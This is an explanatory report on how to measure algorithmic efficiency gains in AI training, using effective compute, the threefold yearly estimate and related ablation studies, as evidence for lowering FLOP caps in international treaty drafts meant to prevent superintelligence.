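# Estimating algorithmic efficiency gains as evidence for lowering international compute limits

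## Compute limits in treaty drafts and why better algorithms weaken them

A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train an AI system. Since 2023, several authors have drafted international treaties that use a numerical ceiling to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less calculation, so a fixed ceiling permits more capable systems every year. The drafts therefore let an international technical organisation (the "treaty body") revise the ceiling. To justify lowering it, the treaty body needs to know how fast the calculation required for a given level of capability is falling, and published estimates of that speed differ widely.

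### Training compute and how to count it

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its outputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations the computer performs in this process. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. People write these very large totals as powers of ten. 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

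FLOP, a total amount of computation, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore need about 5,300 of these chips for a week, or about 100 for a year. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely run at top speed.

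Training compute can be estimated in two ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the hours they ran and the share of that speed they reached. The second uses the size of the model and its training data. For language models, a common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would take about 9 x 10^23 FLOP, just under a limit of 10^24. An inspector with access to both sets of records can check one estimate against the other.

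Deciding which training to count is harder. After pre-training, the main training run, developers do further training, called post-training, so that the model follows instructions or solves problems in steps. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to count post-training. When they wrote, it usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many downstream developers repeat it on the same model, so constant re-measurement would be a burden. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can add as much capability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Omitting these gains may be tolerable in a law that uses compute only to select models for closer scrutiny, but can hardly be justified in a treaty that relies on the count to keep dangerous systems from being built.

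### Why the drafts limit compute instead of capability

Ideally, a treaty against dangerous AI would limit what a system can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed of the drafts, states this preference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for a halt. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained, and testing it afterwards may be too late. MIRI points out in a companion post on its choice of limits that a dangerous system may be impossible to contain once it exists.

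Compute serves as a measurable proxy for a quantity that can't be measured. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute in advance. Afterwards an outsider, such as the company that rented out the chips, can verify the amount without seeing the model's design. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that large-scale training needs big data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

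The link from compute to capability rests on scaling laws, which are patterns found by experiment. As training compute grows, a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls along a fairly smooth curve, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these three correlations is perfect, and they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They therefore want regulators to use compute thresholds as a first filter and then test the models themselves.

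The treaty drafts rely much more on compute as a proxy for capability, since they make a run above the limit illegal whatever the resulting model could do. MIRI defends this as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take and a limit set too high could allow an irreversible mistake. That is a reason to set the limit low, but it doesn't make compute a better measure of capability. The scaling laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI concedes this, and says that because both are improving quickly, the laws cannot forecast precisely what the field as a whole will achieve. A limit such as 10^24 FLOP therefore corresponds to a level of capability only at a given date.

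### The limits in the drafts

The earliest of the treaty drafts is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti (2023) wrote at the AI company Conjecture. It sets two limits, and the agreement by Scher and colleagues sets three.

| Draft | Limit | FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Moratorium Threshold | 10^24 | States prohibit the development, possession and use of the system |
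| Miotti | Danger Threshold | 10^21 | Developers and users must show that they follow safety regulations |
| Scher and colleagues | Strict Threshold | 10^24 | States prohibit the training run |
| Scher and colleagues | Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | States prohibit further training of an existing model |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Developers report the run in advance and need inspectors' approval |

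Miotti does not derive the two figures, which the treaty text calls "imperfect proxies". The parties would later negotiate the creation of an agency to adjust both. In the MIRI draft, a Coalition Technical Body can modify the limits, subject to a veto by the United States and China.

The two drafts that set a prohibition at 10^24 FLOP count operations differently. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the shorter formats are faster but less exact. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which leaves open how to count a run in a shorter format. Scher and colleagues use the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so switching to 8 bits doesn't allow a developer more operations. Faster formats are one way training becomes cheaper, so a treaty body that compares runs across years has to keep its counting rule constant.

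The advocacy organisation ControlAI has published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase consists of national laws and institutions, including licences for models above a certain size, meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase adds international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't cause those controls to collapse. The executive summary describes the purpose of these institutions but gives no limit in FLOP.

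Other proposals share the basic design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, ends by recommending a treaty with a compute threshold. The thresholds vary widely. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, uses 10^27 FLOP in its worked example, a thousand times the prohibition threshold in the other two drafts. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers from 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports from 10^26. Neither bans anything at its threshold.

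Scher and colleagues explain their choices in more detail than Miotti. They set the Monitored Threshold at a level that hobbyists would not cross by accident and at which models have so far appeared harmless. The limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had publicly released the parameters of many of them. A treaty cannot recall the released models, but it can forbid large modifications to them.

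The prohibition at 10^24 FLOP also has to match what inspectors can detect. The draft lets anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is the A100's successor, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so a secret run at the prohibited scale on permitted hardware is possible in principle but impractical.

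The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the compute used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model that took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP. They do not think such models pose the kind of danger that concerns them, but they chose a lower limit because they expect no danger at that scale with current algorithms and because it leaves "a buffer against algorithmic progress".

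Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so the size of that buffer can only be estimated relative to existing models. MIRI assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, citing Ho and colleagues (2024), and adds that newer data suggest a much faster fall. At threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 x 10^24) after fifteen months, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 x 10^24) after roughly eighteen. MIRI imagines that the treaty would enter into force one to two years after the post. By then, on its own assumption, much or all of the margin below these models would be gone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, six months after the draft, repeats the three limits unchanged.

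### What a threefold rate does to a fixed cap

Suppose a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP enters into force today, and the efficiency rate, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year, is three. The treaty forbids training a model that needs 9 x 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. The same capability will need 3 x 10^24 FLOP after one year, which is still above the cap, and 10^24 after two, when anyone may train it with the treaty body's approval. In general, a run at a fixed cap C achieves after t years what would have needed C x r^t at the start, where r is the efficiency rate. This happens without any developer breaking a rule or any change to the treaty's text.

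This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, that the saving is the same for small and large runs, and that research continues. Scher and colleagues want to ban research into better algorithms along with large training runs, and an effective ban would slow the fall. They still provide for changes to the limits because some progress may happen despite the ban.

To keep the original level of capability out of reach, the treaty body would have to divide the cap by nine after two years, to about 1.1 x 10^23 FLOP. The 16 H100s that the hardware rule leaves unmonitored, which needed two years to reach the old cap, would reach the new one in 81 days. Scher and colleagues conclude more generally that the size of the cluster inspectors must watch also shrinks threefold each year, until ordinary consumer computers become a concern. Each cut therefore moves the cap closer to an enforcement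 floor, the level below which unmonitored hardware can break it. A cut also outlaws previously legal training, some of it harmless. Members accept these drawbacks for no gain in safety if the treaty body overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress, but if it underestimates the rate, the cap falls too slowly to keep the original capability out of reach.

Any figure for the rate is an estimate from a limited set of models, and a different set would have given a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times with fresh data and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For example, if a study reports a rate of threefold a year with a 95% interval from twofold to fivefold, then, roughly speaking, the data are compatible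 with any rate in that range and fit poorly with rates outside it. The interval usually narrows with more data and widens if the confidence level is raised, say to 99%, with the same data.

The interval accounts for chance variation in the data but not for flaws in the study's method. If the study used a poor test of capability, or missed the best methods because companies keep them secret, the true rate can lie far outside a narrow interval. For the same reason, two careful studies can report intervals that do not overlap. A treaty body would learn little from which interval is narrower, because the studies may have measured different things. Before it can defend a new limit to governments that stand to lose by it, the body must decide exactly what to measure and how certain the result must be.

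## What algorithmic efficiency and effective compute measure

Any measurement of algorithmic efficiency starts from one stated capability. Call it K. It could be a score of 80% on a particular mathematics test. Let C_K(0) be the smallest amount of training compute with which anyone can reach K in a chosen base year, and C_K(t) the smallest amount that suffices t years later. Algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year is the ratio of the two:

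A(t) = C_K(0) / C_K(t)

If K took 9 x 10^24 FLOP in the base year and takes 3 x 10^24 today, A(t) is 3. At a constant efficiency rate r, A(t) equals r^t. Some researchers instead report a halving time of T months, which corresponds to a yearly rate of 2^(12/T). A compute requirement that halves every eight months therefore falls about 2.8-fold a year. Researchers can observe only the models that developers disclose, and there may be unpublished methods that need less compute.

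Effective compute multiplies the physical compute of a training run by this ratio:

C_eff = C x A(t)

The result expresses a run's compute in base-year FLOP. If A(t) is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 x 10^24, because a developer with base-year methods would have needed that much to match it. Some AI companies use the same quantity in their own safety policies. A treaty could also set a limit L on effective compute, C x A(t), which would make the limit on physical FLOP L / A(t). If L is 10^24 and A(t) triples each year, developers could use about 3.3 x 10^23 FLOP after one year and 3.7 x 10^22 after three. After a little over four years, the ban would begin at 10^22, the level at which Scher and colleagues currently require only a report and approval. The treaty's text would never need amending, but every dispute about the cap would be about the value of A(t).

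*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines effective compute in terms of "effective parameters" and "effective data", because better methods can get more out of each parameter or each token of training data. These are the actual number of parameters, N, and of training tokens, D, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time. Training compute is roughly 6 x N x D, so effective compute is six times the product of the two effective quantities, and their growth rates add up. If effective parameters and effective data each double every 16 months, effective compute doubles every eight months.

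*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the term more broadly. It multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product, rounded down to tenfold a year, is the growth rate of the AI industry's total resources. A treaty body that divided its cap by ten each year would be correcting for cheaper chips and bigger budgets as well as better algorithms. A cap on FLOP already controls the first two, so only the factor of 3 belongs in A(t).

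### Quantities that are easy to confuse

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability and raise the capability that a given amount of compute can achieve. On a graph of capability against training compute, each year's methods form a rising line, and an improvement shifts the line up and to the left. A(t) measures the horizontal shift, which is the reduction in compute. Calculating it from the vertical shift requires the slope of the line.

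Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) show in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* how much the estimated compute saving depends on that slope. They combine results from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single capability score, and model the score as k x log(compute) + b, where k is the slope. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimate k at 0.20 for Meta's Llama 2 models and 0.12 for its Llama 3.1 models. If b rose by 0.3 in a year, about half the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the saving would be 4.5-fold with the Llama 2 slope and twelvefold with the Llama 3.1 slope. A treaty body that had measured exactly how much the permitted models had improved might therefore still not know how far to cut the cap.

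Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that an earlier model had. Ho, Denain and colleagues measure it directly as a check on their main method. They take a narrow band of capability scores, find the first model in it, and look for later models in the band that used less compute than any earlier model there. They then fit a line through these models to get the yearly reduction in compute.

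Progress at the frontier concerns capabilities that no model has reached before. Because no model had the capability in the base year, researchers cannot observe C_K(0) and have to extrapolate it from weaker models. The rate of frontier progress may differ from the rate of catch-up progress, because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on the outputs of the model that got there first.

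With a treaty in force, nearly all new evidence would concern catch-up progress, because developers who obey the cap would mostly be recreating abilities that larger, older models already had. This evidence is directly relevant to keeping new training runs from matching the frontier models of the base year, but only indirectly relevant to superintelligence, which no model has reached.

Compute savings also arise at different stages of a model's development and use. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measure only pre-training. They exclude better fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected dataset), prompts that make a model reason in steps, and search methods, although they acknowledge that these can improve a finished model significantly. More efficient inference, the running of a trained model, lets users produce more answers with the same compute but does not change the training compute.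 Genewein and colleagues use separate rates for training, inference and the prices that companies charge, and note that competition between companies also lowers prices.

The rates of algorithmic progress cited in the treaty drafts don't always cover the same kinds of training as the drafts' limits. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But the threefold rate they cite comes from the study of pre-training by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, so it leaves out part of the progress that their cap needs to account for.

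### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare improvements made at different stages by converting each one into training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) did this for "post-training enhancements", techniques that developers or users apply to a finished model. They compared the benchmark scores of a model trained with compute C with and without the enhancement. Then they estimated C', the training compute the model would have needed to reach the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C'/C.

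For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned a language model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is at least 20-fold. The table gives this and four other examples from their review.

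| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: a prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Verification: a verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
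| Learning from a teacher: fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

More training compute tends to improve a model at most tasks, but an enhancement may help with only a few, as the InstructGPT row shows. A gain of 5 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results and ran no experiments. They could often give only a lower bound, and they do not have high confidence in any single estimate.

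The review describes the models of 2023, when most enhancements took little compute to add to a finished model. Since then, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have begun to train models to reason at length before they answer, a technique that users once added with a prompt. Ho, Denain and colleagues report that every model in their 2025 data that advanced the capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

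*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) redefines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). A new method needs C / f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C, so the saving may differ between small and large runs. The paper also found that gains overlap in experiments on small language models. The separate gains from a set of improvements multiplied to 21.7, but combining the improvements gave a gain of only 7.9. A treaty body that multiplied the gains in a catalogue of published techniques would therefore overestimate A(t) and lower the cap too far.

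### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how falling training costs affect the distribution of AI capabilities. It adapts a distinction that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) drew for training data. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls each year. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, so the largest investors reach levels no one has reached before. Large investors therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and those capabilities then spread to others.

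Both effects are defined in terms of dollars. In the model by Pilz and colleagues, hardware prices determine how many operations an investment buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. They give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper computing and better algorithms together produced this 200-fold fall. Under a cap set in FLOP, only better algorithms change what a permitted run can achieve. Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a run at the cap, which gives inspectors more people to watch.

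A treaty cap must track the access effect, measured in FLOP, because its purpose is to keep a given capability out of everyone's reach. The performance effect describes what happens if the treaty body fails to cut the cap. Whether or not the cap is cut, the largest investors' advantage shrinks, because a company with a hundred times its rivals' budget is held to the same FLOP limit per training run.

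Thresholds in ordinary regulation can serve a different purpose from a treaty cap. Erben, Negele and colleagues advise regulators to use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models (*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre). They think tracking a fixed level of capability is increasingly difficult because algorithms keep improving. Their kind of threshold has to rise as the leading developers train larger models. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a treaty cap, so a treaty body cannot simply borrow a regulator's method for updating a threshold.

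### Four cases that test the count

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the "student") on the outputs of a larger one (the "teacher"). Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Under this definition, the student's training counts towards a cap on training FLOP, but the teacher's earlier training does not. Read literally, the definition also excludes the computation the teacher uses to generate its outputs, since that changes no parameters. The cap therefore misses much of the computation behind the student's abilities. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, and they list distillation among the techniques that need a rule for attributing compute.

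Distillation also complicates the estimate of A(t), because a distilled model appears to have reached its capability with very little compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues drop such models from their main analysis, but they acknowledge that outsiders often can't identify them, and that OpenAI may have partly distilled even its leading model o3 from GPT-4.5. A treaty body should drop distilled models if it wants to know whether training algorithms have improved, but keep them if it wants to know what someone can achieve with a run just below the cap. Dozens of openly released models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would remain available as teachers, although a halt would stop the supply of stronger ones.

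Fine-tuning an old model raises a similar difficulty, even though Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for it. Davidson and colleagues found in their review that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3 x 10^24 FLOP, so 1% is 3 x 10^22 FLOP. The treaty would allow a run of that size if inspectors approved it, and a run at 0.1% would fall below the reporting level as well. If the fine-tuning brought a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some task, the model would perform on that task like one trained with 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the 10^24 FLOP cap on training. The FLOP count measures only the compute used for fine-tuning, not the resulting gain. The draft's definitions also leave open whether several small runs on the same model add up to one large one.

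A model can also improve by using more computation when it answers (inference), for example by writing out its reasoning or by producing a hundred answers and selecting the best. A cap on training FLOP doesn't count this computation, though it does count any training that teaches the model to reason at length. Scher and colleagues left inference unrestricted because controls on it would be more invasive. They concede that an innovation that made much better use of inference would pose "a major risk to the agreement".

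When measuring efficiency, the treaty body can deal with this by fixing how much computation a model may use per answer on the test for K. Without such a rule, it could mistake the effect of more computation per answer for a better training method. In the verification example in the table, a model that generated 100 answers per question would appear to need less than one twenty-sixth of the training compute.

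The FLOP count works best for lower numerical precision because the draft by Scher and colleagues counts either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is larger. If a developer performs 10^24 8-bit operations, and two of these equal one 16-bit operation, the 16-bit equivalent is 5 x 10^23, so the run counts as 10^24. The same number of 32-bit operations would count as 2 x 10^24.

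Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training makes a run faster and cheaper, so a treaty body that estimated A(t) from chip-hours or dollars would wrongly record the switch as algorithmic progress. The number format still matters for enforcement. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 unmonitored H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit training. With 16-bit training, they would need about four.

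### Whether a single A(t) exists

All these formulas use one number for a given year, although the ratio depends on the capability chosen. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific text. The gain was about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. The direct measurements of catch-up progress by Ho, Denain and colleagues vary even more. The compute requirement fell about 400-fold a year for capability scores from 1.2 to 1.5, but twofold a year for scores from 2.0 to 2.3. Much of this spread may be chance, since each band contained only 6 to 12 models, and Ho, Denain and colleagues call the method "quite unreliable". However, the definition of A(t) also allows the true rates to differ between bands.

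Gundlach and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. If a new method's advantage grows with the size of the training run, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers compare it with. The same series of increasingly large models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. On this view, A(t) compares particular methods at a particular scale, and "today's algorithms" have no general efficiency that a treaty could refer to.

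A treaty body can accept this objection and still set a cap. It does not need a general A(t) if it fixes a list of capabilities that it wants to keep out of reach, such as finding security flaws in software or carrying out AI research. For each one it would specify a test, a pass mark, a computation budget per answer and a rule on distilled models. It would compare old and new methods on runs close to the size of the cap. Each capability K then has its own ratio, A_K(t). Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that their method also works with a selected set of benchmarks, provided that enough models have taken the same tests. To be sure of keeping every listed capability out of reach, the body would follow the one whose compute requirement falls fastest:

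cap(t) = L / (largest A_K(t))

This rule makes the cap well defined but favours deep cuts. When the body picks the largest of several uncertain estimates, it tends to pick one that chance has pushed upwards, so a longer list of capabilities leads to a lower cap even if algorithms have not improved any faster. Models also reach the top scores on most benchmarks within months or years, and the body would have to replace those tests while keeping new results comparable with earlier ones. Finally, the list can contain only capabilities that somebody knows how to test in existing models, so governments would have to agree in advance that these are close enough to the dangerous ones to justify a cut.

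## The threefold yearly estimate and its dependence on training scale

MIRI's assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year comes from a statistical study of language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also relies on the figure, using it to argue that inspectors must either monitor a large amount of hardware from the start or keep adding more. The method behind the figure grew out of earlier work on image recognition, where researchers first noticed how much the measured rate depends on what they hold fixed.

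### Forerunners in image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute successive models needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown retrained later models from public code and counted the FLOP each had used by the time it matched AlexNet. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, a rate of 1.7-fold a year.

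Small choices had a large effect on this result. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. They also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much training adjusts the parameters at each stage. This often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing the models' final accuracy.

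Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to measuring progress at a single level of performance. The harder the target, the more extra compute early models may need to reach it, and the more compute later algorithms seem to save. They argued that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold with the choice of target. They instead fitted an equation to the published results of many image classifiers, relating accuracy to compute, data and year of publication. They estimated that the compute requirement halves every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. This is a 2.5-fold reduction per year, with an interval from 1.4-fold to eightfold.

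### From 231 language models to a yearly rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the same approach for language models in their 2024 study. They collected results for more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and kept the 231 for which they knew the test result, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. The models date from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

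The starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the equation to real models. In their main fit, Ho and colleagues left out E, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, and found that this made no difference to the halving time.

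They then let both errors shrink as the publication year Y advances from a base year Y0:

L = (a/N^α) x e^(-g(Y - Y0)) + (b/D^β) x e^(-h(Y - Y0))

Here g and h are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce the two errors while N and D stay the same. A reduction at rate g lowers the loss by as much as adding parameters at a rate of g/α would. Effective parameters therefore grow at the rate g/α, and effective data at the rate h/β. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, so the halving time in years is

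T = ln 2 / (g/α + h/β)

The fitted values were α = 0.068, g = 0.004, β = 0.040 and h = 0.036. Effective parameters then grow at a rate of about 0.06 a year and effective data at 0.90. Dividing ln 2 (0.69) by the sum of these rates, 0.96, gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or a little under nine months. Ho and colleagues also repeated the fit on many random resamples of the data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

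The table converts these halving times into yearly factors. A shorter halving time means faster progress, so the lower end of each halving-time interval corresponds to the upper end of the yearly-factor interval.

| Estimate | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Yearly factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 9 (4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
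| Ho and colleagues, preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, ten best equations together | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |

The "threefold" in the treaty literature is 2.7 or 2.9 rounded up. The last row comes from a check on the method, in which Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation and pooled the results of the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit. The central estimate barely changed, but the interval became so wide that its upper end is of no practical use. The narrower interval in the row above holds only if their preferred equation is correct.

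Another estimate comes from later models that matched three well-known older ones with less compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's performance, every 5.9 months for GPT-2's and every 6.9 months for Gopher's, or yearly gains of 1.7, 4.1 and 3.3 times. These results are compatible with a gain of about threefold a year, but they again vary with the level of performance. A separate test gave no strong evidence that progress sped up during the period.

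### The contributions of compute and the transformer

Ho and colleagues calculate that, at their estimated rate, better algorithms were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute between 2014 and 2023. Over the same years, developers increased the physical compute of training runs about a million-fold. In a second calculation, they compare pairs of older and newer models and attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. This supports the basic idea of a cap, since a limit on FLOP restricts the scaling that has historically contributed more than algorithms.

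The most important change in model design was the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The leading earlier design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer instead compares the tokens in a passage with one another directly. To measure the benefit, Ho and colleagues added a term to their equation that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was a 4.6% reduction. Loss falls so slowly with added compute that this small reduction has the same effect as a 7.2-fold increase in training compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At the average rate of algorithmic progress, the field would have needed almost two years to gain as much.

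### Weaknesses of the estimate

The data are noisy because researchers split text into tokens in different ways and test their models under slightly different conditions, and many papers leave out the details. Newer models also tend to read longer passages at once, which improves prediction. Ho and colleagues estimate that the yearly drop in loss from longer passages was 10 to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress. They think inconsistent testing has too small an effect to explain their result, because a year of progress reduces perplexity (another way of expressing the loss) by about 10%.

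The study's use of loss matters more for a treaty, because loss measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles and other standard texts, not what else the model can do. The study also ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

Most of the models in the study were also small compared with the treaty limits. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 x 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the range between the approval level and the prohibition starts where most of these data end, so applying the estimate there relies largely on extrapolation.

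Compute and algorithms also improved together. Large runs are mostly recent and use recent methods, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they never observed a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, between any two models in their data. They also warn that some innovations may lose their value in larger runs, while others may bring little or no benefit in small ones. Three of their alternative equations allowed for different or changing scaling exponents, the constants that set how quickly loss falls as a model grows. These equations predicted the data almost as well as the preferred one. The historical data therefore do not show whether an improvement saves the same share of compute at every scale. The later benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues included too few suitable models to examine the question.

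### Experiments on the source of the gains

If algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient, we should be able to list the improvements responsible and add up their effects. Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attempted this. They began with ablation experiments on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation experiment, a researcher swaps one component of a working model for an alternative and measures how much this changes the compute needed to reach the same loss.

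| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a stable range) | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |
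| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |

None of these changes halved the compute requirement, and their gains overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them at once to approximate an early transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, although multiplying the four separate gains gives 3.55.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. To match the loss that a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. They then took estimates from other papers for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token; 3 for better datasets; and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about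 290.

Their explanation is that the most important gains grow with the size of the training run. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and plotted the loss, minus an unavoidable part of 1.9, against training compute C. For both designs, the remaining loss falls as a power of C. The exponent was -0.093 for the modern transformer and -0.067 for the LSTM, so added compute helps a transformer more. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The exponent for the early transformer was -0.089, almost the same as for the modern one, which suggests that the smaller improvements save about the same share of compute at every scale they tested.

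Given the two exponents, replacing an LSTM run of size C with an equally good transformer run reduces compute by a factor proportional to C^(1 - 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the size of the LSTM run therefore makes the saving about 1.9 times larger.

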